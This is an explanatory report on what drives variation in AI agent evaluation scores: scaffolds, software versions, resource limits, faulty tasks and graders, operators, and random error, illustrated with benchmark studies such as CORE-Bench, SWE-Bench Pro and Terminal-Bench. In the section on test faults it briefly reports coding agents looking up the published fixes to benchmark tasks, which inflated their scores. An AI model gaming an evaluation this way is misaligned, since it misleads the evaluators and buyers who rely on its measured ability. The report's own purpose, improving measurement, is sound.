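# Sources of variation in evaluations of AI agents: implementation, task and operator effects

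## What an agent evaluation measures and what can change the result

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. The model reads the situation and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the outcome, and this repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. Developers and buyers judge agents by evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved, which readers tend to attribute to the model.

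That number also depends on the program around the model, the choice of tasks and any people who take part. Anyone drawing a conclusion from it needs to know how large these effects are and whether the evaluation separated them.

### One evaluation and its parts

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a corrected version with 39 tasks from computer science, social science and medicine. In each task, the agent receives a research paper's code, data and README file and must report specific results that the code should produce. It gets no installation instructions, so it has to get the software working before it can run the analysis. A grader, the logic that checks the outcome, marks the answer right or wrong. One attempt at one task is a run.

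In one set of runs the model was GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The effort setting controls how much the network reasons before answering, so GPT-5.4 at high effort counts here as a different model. The program around the model is the scaffold, or harness. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found four main ingredients: a loop that decides the next step, a set of tools, a way to track state, and a strategy for fitting a long history into the limited text a model can take in at once. The designs differ widely, with one scaffold giving the model no tools to call and another giving it 37. A model running in a particular scaffold is a system. The system's implementation is everything about it except the model, including the software version, time limit and computing environment.

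GPT-5.4 at medium effort did worst in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold, where it solved 20 of the 39 tasks (51.3%), compared with 37 (94.9%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning mode off, did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved all 39 tasks, compared with 32 in a third scaffold, OpenCode.

A single task shows how that can happen. The agent had to rerun a classification program and report its accuracy statistic. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6 met broken links in the same scaffold, replaced them and got the answer right. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI ran the program, traced a crash to an overlong file path, changed one setting and also got the answer right. Opus 4.6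 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, computed the correct value, but the 2,700-second time limit ran out before the evaluation collected it, so the run was scored as a failure, the same as GPT-5.4's wrong figure.

Nobody helped the agents during these runs. An operator is a person who instructs, supervises or corrects an agent while it works, and a separate part of the same study included operators. Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the person only started it. In the other six, the person intervened with anything from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction, so the results were the joint work of a person and a system.

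### Which object the score describes

An evaluation of "an agent" tests the harness and the model working together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Readers often interpret published scores differently. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people treat the same score as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. The paper argues that only the deployment interpretation is currently well defined.

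*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "object of measurement" for the thing a score is supposed to describe. The choice of object determines what counts as error. Suppose a model does unusually well in one scaffold because the two suit each other. A company that will deploy that exact pair wants the score to reflect the good fit, while a researcher who ranks models regardless of scaffold wants its effect averaged out across scaffolds.

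Whether an evaluation ranks systems or models makes a large difference in practice. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks with generalizability theory, a statistical method for judging how far a result carries over to new conditions. The method produces a coefficient from 0 to 1, the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the systems or models being ranked. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of systems, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models. A model's own score is still a meaningful idea, which Hardy and colleagues define as the part of the model's performance that should persist across tasks and scaffolds like those in the sample. A leaderboard that runs each model in only one scaffold lacks the data to estimate it.

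### Main effects and interactions

The invented example below gives the remaining terms precise meanings. One model runs in two scaffolds, P and Q, on two kinds of task, with trained or untrained operators. The figures are true long-run success rates, so differences between them are not due to chance.

| | Code repair, untrained operators | Code repair, trained operators | Data analysis, untrained operators | Data analysis, trained operators |
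|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold P | 50% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Scaffold Q | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |

The design has three factors (scaffold, task and training) with two levels each. It is crossed, meaning that it includes all eight combinations of levels, or cells. The main effect of a factor is the change in the result when that factor changes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. The four cells for scaffold P average 45% and the four for Q average 50%, so the main effect of switching from P to Q is +5 points. Code repair averages 60% and data analysis 35%, so the main effect of moving from code repair to data analysis is −25 points. Untrained operators average 40% and trained ones 55%, so the main effect of training is +15 points.

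Those three numbers don't show that the better agent for data analysis depends on whether the operators are trained. With untrained operators, P scores 30% and Q scores 20%, but with trained operators, P scores 40% and Q scores 50%. A team of untrained data analysts that chose Q for its five-point higher average would score ten points lower than it would with P.

An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Scaffold and training do not interact on code repair, where Q adds 10 points for both trained and untrained operators, and training adds 10 points in either scaffold. On data analysis, training adds 10 points in P and 30 in Q, and the difference of 20 points is the interaction. Averaged over both groups of operators, the two scaffolds have the same success rate on data analysis, but P is 10 points better for untrained operators and Q is 10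 points better for trained ones. If a fraction *t* of the operators have had training, P succeeds at a rate of 30 + 10*t* per cent and Q at 20 + 30*t* per cent, so Q is the better choice when more than half of them are trained.

A main effect is therefore always an average over a particular mix of conditions. The +5 for scaffold Q is an average over equal amounts of both kinds of work and equal numbers of trained and untrained operators. It would be +10 for a firm that does only code repair.

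Interactions of this size occur in real data. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with each of three scaffolds on 101 command-line tasks and averaged three runs of each. Every task was run in two modes: with full instructions at the start, and with a simulated user who gave the instructions gradually and sometimes changed them. The simulated user follows a script, so these data cannot show differences between human operators. With full instructions, changing the scaffold from Claude Code to Codex raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 44.6% to 58.5% and lowered that of Claude Opus 5 from 58.2% to 46.5%. In Codex, the simulated user raised the success rate of Opus 5 by 9.0 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by the same amount. In Claude Code, the average across all 11 models barely changed, from 47.4% without the simulated user to 46.8% with it.

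### Random error

The same system can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next with nothing changed between them. This variation is random error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, a task it solves in four of five runs scores 0.36, and a task it solves in half its runs scores 0.

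An agent's results vary randomly between runs, so its score depends on how the publisher combines them, and readers need to know the method to interpret the score. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 98%.

Random error can also be mistaken for the effect of a factor. When Liu and colleagues compared matched runs with and without the simulated user in Claude Code, 17.9% went from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. They take this as a sign that the user's participation changes which tasks get solved. Some of these changes would have occurred without the user, because two identical runs of a system that solves a task half of the time will disagree half of the time. Only disagreement beyond what repeated runs in the same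 mode show can be attributed to the user.

Results vary more when an evaluation has few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267 on a customer-service test. The test had 15 tasks for each combination of model and scaffold, so the largest shift is equivalent to passing four more or four fewer tasks.

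### Confounding

More runs reduce random error but not confounding, in which two factors change together so that their effects can't be separated. Suppose someone tests scaffold P with untrained operators and scaffold Q with trained ones, on code repair only. The results are 50% and 70%, so Q will appear to be 20 points better than P. The table shows that 10 of those points come from the scaffold and 10 from the training. A thousand more runs would only make the estimates of 50% and 70% more precise. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If trained operators use P and untrained ones use Q, both scaffolds score 60% and look equal.

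On data analysis, the same faulty comparison gives 30% against 50%, again a gap of 20 points, but this gap can't be divided between the switch to Q and operator training in a single correct way. If the switch comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and training then adds 30. If training comes first, it adds 10 points, and the switch adds another 10. When factors interact, an experimenter has to report the score for each combination, because the effect of each factor depends on the level of the other.

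Public leaderboards mix the effects of model and scaffold when each company's models run only in that company's scaffold. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks contributed by scientists, puts Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 30.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 22.4%. No Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code, so the 7.6-point gap is between two combinations of model and scaffold and cannot be attributed to the models alone. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 also ran in Claude Code, so comparisons between them and the Claude models do hold the scaffold fixed. Liu and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in both scaffolds on other tasks. With each model in its own developer's scaffold and full instructions at the start, the two score almost the same, at 58.2% and 58.5%. Opus 5 leads by 13.6 points when both run in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 12.0 when both run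 in Codex.

A milder case comes from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.1%. When both ran in the neutral scaffold Terminus 2, Fable 5 led with 80.4% to GPT-5.5's 78.2%. Each score has a margin of about two points, so random error could account for either ordering. Research on how agents behave has also confounded scaffold and model. Rombaut notes that one earlier study compared a scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3, so readers cannot tell whether the scaffold or the model caused the differences in behaviour.

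*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) made the same complaint earlier about experiments on search algorithms, which it compared to track meets. An author tested a new algorithm against existing ones on standard problems and published if it won. Hooker thought differences in computer speed were the smallest difficulty because researchers could adjust for them. Programming skill, parameter tuning and effort were much harder to equalise, especially when a new method was compared with commercial code refined over decades. The test problems were also suspect, since many had first appeared in papers presenting an algorithm that solved them well. And because authors put every clever technique they knew into their programs, the comparison could show which program was faster but not why.

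Hooker's remedy was to compare programs that were identical except for the one feature in question, even if all of them were slow. He also recommended factorial experiments, which test combinations of several factors and so can measure interactions. Tuning then becomes one more factor to vary, so researchers don't have to decide how much of it is fair. He thought contests were suitable for developing finished products but not for research into causes. Agent evaluation has a similar distinction between choosing a system to deploy and finding out what a model contributes to it. Hooker could strip an algorithm down to plain code, but a model cannot act without some scaffold, so evaluators have to measure the scaffold's influence by changing it.

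## How implementation changes the result for the same model

An agent's implementation is everything a tester could change while keeping the model and the test the same. It includes the scaffold, the software version, the token and time limits, the machine, and how the tester accesses the model. Task instructions, graders and rules about internet access are part of the test, because changing any of them changes what the agent has to do or what counts as success.

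### The parts of an implementation

A scaffold sends the model standing instructions along with each task, and these prompts influence how the model divides its effort. The effect can be small. In one experiment that Rombaut cites, adding or removing instructions to write tests changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. Detailed prompts can also hurt performance. METR (2026), a research group that measures what agents can do, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, whose prompts ask for to-do lists on long tasks. In one run the model wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to untick finished items.

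Tools determine which actions the model can take and what information it gets back. Some CORE-Bench questions concern a figure, and an agent can answer them from the text output of the paper's code or by looking at the image. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Across the models and scaffolds they examined, reading the image gave the right answer 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code and was looking for another way to answer.

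The control loop determines what happens between one call to the model and the next. In the simplest loop, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR's Triframe scaffold makes several calls before each action. One call produces advice, others propose actions, and a further set rates the proposals so that the scaffold can carry out the highest-rated one. Most scaffolds mix such patterns, as 11 of Rombaut's 13 do, so the label "ReAct agent" gives little information about an agent's implementation. Letting GPT-5.4 run more subagents at once in Codex CLI made no clear difference on CORE-Bench. Nadgir and colleagues found scores between 92.3% and 97.4%, a range of two tasks, with no trend as the number of subagents allowed changed.

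When a scaffold shortens a long history to fit the model's limit, it may cut out an error message, and the agent may then repeat the mistake. A scaffold's own limits can also be incompatible with a model's. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding models in several scaffolds, included two models whose context length conflicted with a limit hard-coded in Claude Code. Requests to these models failed in Claude Code but worked in OpenHands, another scaffold. The researchers had to work around the conflict before they could measure how well the models coded.

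A scaffold can do so much of a task that different models get the same result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a test in which the agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicate records and totals, and submits the rest. In the original scaffold, fixed code retried failed requests, cleaned the data and submitted it, and the submitted records were identical for seven models of very different ability. When the models had to do those steps themselves and their submissions were compared with the true records, four got everything right and two got nothing right.

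Limits on tokens or time turn an unfinished solution into a failure, but how often this happens depends on the task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens to attack simulated computer networks, and its performance was still improving at the limit. But when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, it saw almost no change. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues traced 17 of 56 failures to timeouts, and in 14 of those, the agent kept attempting repairs that didn't work.

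A new software version can change any or all of these parts at once. Outsiders often can't see what changed, because products such as Claude Code come without published source code. Versions can also be confounded with models. For example, Nadgir and colleagues tested the reliability of GPT-5.1 in version 0.122 of Codex CLI and of four other models in version 0.130.0. None of the comparisons in this section changes only the version, so they give no estimate of its effect.

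Testers can reach a model through a developer interface, which lets them supply their own scaffold, or through a finished product. The developer interface still imposes some settings. In the trade-records study, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the interfaces for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting, so those two models ran at their providers' defaults. Products include prompts and tools designed for a user who can reply. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help when there was no user to reply. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, still argues that measuring the best current performance requires products like Claude Code, even though they make results harder to reproduce.

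### Faults in the test itself

A score can also change because of problems with the benchmark's tasks or grading. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 78% on the original CORE-Bench Hard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard, explains how manual checking raised this to 95% with no change to the model or its implementation. The automatic grader had rejected valid answers because of tiny numerical differences or ambiguous questions, and one task depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

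Such faults are common in coding tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, some for minor defects. In some runs, an agent correctly edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to edit, so the grader could not apply its own changes and failed the answer. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed a total of 44 runs this way.

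Other faults raise scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that agents were looking up the published fixes. When it hid the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two models grew from 12 points to 19, so the open environment had also distorted the comparison between them.

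A mistake in setting up the environment can also change the starting conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the model a head start.

Sometimes an agent's implementation and the test software fail only in combination. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study, two scaffolds supplied a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs the agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's copy and the grader then crashed, although either copy would have worked if the agent and the grader had both used it.

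### Memory and processing power

Hardware limits are part of the test if its rules set them, and otherwise part of the implementation. Two testers can follow the same written specification and still run agents under different limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this happening with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's setup enforced these recommendations as strict maximums and killed any container (the isolated environment in which an agent works) that exceeded them even for a moment. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed them temporarily.

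Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same tasks under six settings for computing resources, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. Success was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (*p* < 0.01), and most of the improvement came from the more generous settings. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut environment failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but had no clear effect on success (*p* = 0.40). Most of the agents whose containers crashed had not been on track to solve the task.

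When memory was raised beyond three times the recommended amount, success rose by almost 4 points while environment failures fell by only 1.6. The extra memory had begun to make new approaches possible. In one statistical model-fitting task, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages. With little memory, the container fails during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours some models over others, so the effect of hardware can depend on which model is being tested.

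The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times at each memory setting, and raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction across several Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. Its staff also noticed that success varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

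### Changing only the scaffold

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, once per task. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't have this limit. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

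| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) | 7.5 points |

The scaffold affected Inkling's results. Inkling solved 66 tasks only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a split far too uneven to be explained by chance. For GLM-5.3, no difference between scaffolds was statistically significant. The largest, between mini-swe-agent and Pi, had a 95% interval from 2.8 points in favour of Pi to 0.9 in favour of mini-swe-agent, so a large effect on these tasks is unlikely. Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap was significant on its own (*p* = 0.03), but it was the only significant result among six comparisons for the two models, so it is weak evidence of a scaffold effect.

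*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found larger shifts on tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by looking up and changing shop records. The researchers ran three models in each of the test's four scaffolds. The tool-calling scaffold uses the structured requests built into the model's interface, and the few-shot scaffold adds worked examples. In the act scaffold, the model writes its actions as text, and in the react scaffold, it writes out its reasoning first. Each combination of model and scaffold ran once on each of the same 15 tasks.

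| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| few-shot | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| act | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| react | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

The shift of 0.267 is GPT-4o's drop from ten solved tasks with tool-calling to six with react. It solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time. The researchers also repeated one combination, Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, without changing anything, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference is half the size of the largest scaffold effect. Comparing the best and worst of four scaffolds exaggerates the effect further, because the extreme scores are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

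Still, react came last for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the results independent, the same one would come last all three times in about one case in 16. The size of the effect is very uncertain. An effect as large as Inkling's 7.5 points would be about one task in 15, so the tau-bench comparison could easily miss it. Larger tests have random error too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

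The contrast probably has causes besides chance. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve nearly every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a better scaffold can add little. Among the 51 hardest tasks, the gap between scaffolds grows to four tasks for Kimi K3 and 11 for Inkling but stays at one for GLM-5.3. Also, all three coding scaffolds give the model a command line, so a model without a search tool can search by typing a command. A customer-service agent that struggles with the format its scaffold requires has no such substitute.

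Dan and colleagues also removed some obstacles that other users would face. Pi and OpenCode would not install in some of the task environments until the researchers made repairs. When a run hit the time limit or an infrastructure fault without passing, they reran it once and counted the second result. Treating all nine combinations alike makes the comparison fairer, but a team without those repairs could see larger differences between scaffolds.

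Token use can vary much more than success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with almost the same success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. The paper links the difference in token use to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command.

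### Commercial scaffolds against standard ones

CORE-Bench produced one of the largest scaffold effects on record. The leaderboard team built CORE-Agent to test every model in the same scaffold. Before any grading corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 44% to 62% with the same change, but the older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

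These figures should be read with some caution because the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for each of these systems, and the test had only 45 tasks. On the corrected version with 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Opus 4.5. It solved 32 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, even though only the Claude Code runs had reasoning switched on. The tasks, grading and reasoning settings all differ between the two comparisons, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap from 36 points to 8. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between CORE-Agent and Codex CLI was measured on the corrected version, so faulty grading cannot explain every large scaffold effect.

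An agent can also solve the same number of tasks in two scaffolds but not the same tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds tested with this model. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds alter which tasks a model can solve. Some of the differences must be random, however, since repeated runs in one scaffold would also differ.

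METR found no advantage for the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half of the time. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

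The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the common complaint that METR understates progress because its scaffold is "almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex". METR's comparison does not support this for the two models it tested. It also does not show how much Claude Code and Codex help in ordinary use, where a person often checks the work and replies. METR notes that its connection to the products was rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might have done better in Codex.

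### Earlier evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers had met the same problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) compared different published programs for the same learning algorithm on simulated robot-control tasks. The programs gave markedly different results, even though researchers had treated them as interchangeable. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) examined why an algorithm called PPO had outperformed an older one, TRPO. Researchers had credited PPO's new way of limiting each learning step, but its program also contained small additions, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Tests of both algorithms with and without these additions showed that the additions accounted for most of PPO's advantage.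 A new agent scaffold may likewise owe its success to a longer time limit or a better error message rather than to the feature its designers advertise.

### Scaffolds used in training

The model and its implementation are hardest to separate when a developer trains the model inside the scaffold it will later use. Under the definition used here, any changes that training makes to the neural network are part of the model, while any program that must still run alongside the network is part of the implementation, even if it was used in training.

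An experiment in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) shows that the effects of a model and its implementation can be separated in practice. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model and kept adapting its scaffold as it learned. Some adaptations were written advice on how to approach particular repairs. The benefit remained after the researchers removed this advice, so the model had learned it. Other adaptations were new tools and hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. Removing these lowered the score by up to 7.7 points, so that part of the benefit still depended on the implementation. The paper treats the trained network and its tools as a single product, which is sensible for someone who will deploy both.

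A model trained with a particular scaffold may have no meaningful score outside it. *CoTrace* (2026) tested one such model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. The model solved 24.7% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it, where the number of runs that ended without a proposed repair fell from 155 to 64. *DCAS* tested four models that developers had trained further for coding, and each did worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. One model's score fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Training on examples in several formats did not remove the problem.

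*CoEvoBench* (2026) found that the same change of scaffold could have opposite effects on two versions of a model. Its reference scaffold raised the score of a standard version of Qwen3.5-9B from 30.2% to 37.8%, but lowered the score from 19.8% to 2.6% for a version that AI agents had trained alongside scaffolds of their own design.

These are interactions between model and scaffold, and they are a reason to keep the two separate. If the scaffold counted as part of the model, each comparison would be between two different models, and we couldn't describe how much a network depends on its scaffold. The results also undermine the idea of a neutral scaffold. Running every model in mini-swe-agent puts a model trained in OpenHands at a disadvantage that its users may never experience.

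*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of training, arguing that developers now train leading models on so much agent work that the models can do what scaffolds used to do, and so need less help from any particular one. Its evidence is only suggestive and comes mainly from successive releases of DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.3's steady results across three scaffolds fit this view, and much of the contrary evidence comes from models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. But the large commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested also lost about 12 to 14 points when switched from their own developer's scaffold to a competitor's. Training may have adapted those models to one scaffold in particular. Testing this would require versions of the same model trained in different scaffolds, which outside researchers cannot make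 when the developer does not release the model's weights.

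## Dividing a coding agent's score between model and scaffold

Several groups argue that a coding agent's scaffold matters about as much as its model. Epoch AI makes this claim about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source Python projects. *How good is your harness?* makes it about Terminal-Bench 2.0, because choosing the best scaffold raised scores about as much as choosing the best model. Zhang and colleagues cite independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in a model.

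The claim rests on three assumptions. Scores must differ about as much between scaffolds running the same model as between models running in the same scaffold. Those differences must come from the scaffolds, rather than from chance or from the teams that built them. And a scaffold must help different models by similar amounts, because otherwise it has no single effect to compare with the model's. Public leaderboards offer a way to check these assumptions without running new evaluations, because teams have already submitted results for many models and scaffolds.

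### One model in nine scaffolds

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the RealCLI team, analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Only 61 named a single usable model. From these, they identified 30 models and 34 scaffolds, paired in 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of the tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 across eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o across six. The median range was 15.6 points when the same model was run in different scaffolds and 12.0 points when the same scaffold was run with different models. By that measure, the scaffold matters slightly more than the model. The scores of the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points.

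Some of this variation would occur even with the same scaffold. Five combinations of model and scaffold had more than one submission, and the median range between those repeats was 5.4 points. The largest range was 23.2 points, for three submissions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, which scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. They were submitted on different dates, so the same name probably covers different versions. Comparing 5.4 points with 29.8 also slightly exaggerates the scaffold's effect, because a range of nine results tends to be wider than a range of two or three.

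Liu and colleagues then estimated the two effects together by fitting each combination's score as a constant plus a scaffold effect plus a model effect, using 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, a ratio of 0.78, and they concluded that the two "contribute comparably". The fit explained 98.9% of the variance in the scores, but this is weaker evidence that the effects are additive than it appears, because the fit estimated 16 numbers from 20 scores. A fit that flexible would explain about 79% of the variance, on average, if the scores were random.

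### Scaffold orderings that reverse

A better check is to compare one scaffold's lead over another across different models. EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between those leads, 44 tasks, is the interaction between model and scaffold. Liu and colleagues calculated nine such interactions and recalculated each on 100,000 random resamples of the 500 tasks. Six of the nine remained statistically significant after a correction for running nine tests.

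Liu and colleagues found two cases in which changing the model reversed which scaffold scored higher. EPAM's scaffold scored higher than Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower than both with GPT-4o. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the GPT-4o scores as 26% for EPAM and 38% to 39% for the other two. The percentage scale can shrink a scaffold's lead, because high scores leave less room to improve, but it cannot explain these reversals.

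These reversals are less certain than their significance tests suggest, because Liu and colleagues resampled tasks but not submissions. EPAM trails Agentless by 12 or 13 points with GPT-4o and leads it by only 2 or 3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which together make up the interaction of 15.1 points. The lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rests on an average of three EPAM submissions whose scores differ by up to 23 points. If EPAM had submitted only its weakest result, it would have trailed Agentless with both models.

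*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides firmer evidence from an experiment with repeats, which ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two repeats, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with DeepSeek, so OpenCode's lead may be limited to hard tasks.

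A likely cause of Qwen's deficit is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue when a response reached the length limit. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed.

Most scaffold changes mattered much less. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same as repeating the test with nothing changed, while switching models changed 26%.

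### A model of the log-odds of success

Bulut used item response theory to estimate how much of the overall spread in ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, which ranges and reversals don't measure. Testing organisations use this method to estimate candidates' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Bulut's analysis treats each submission as a candidate and each task as a question.

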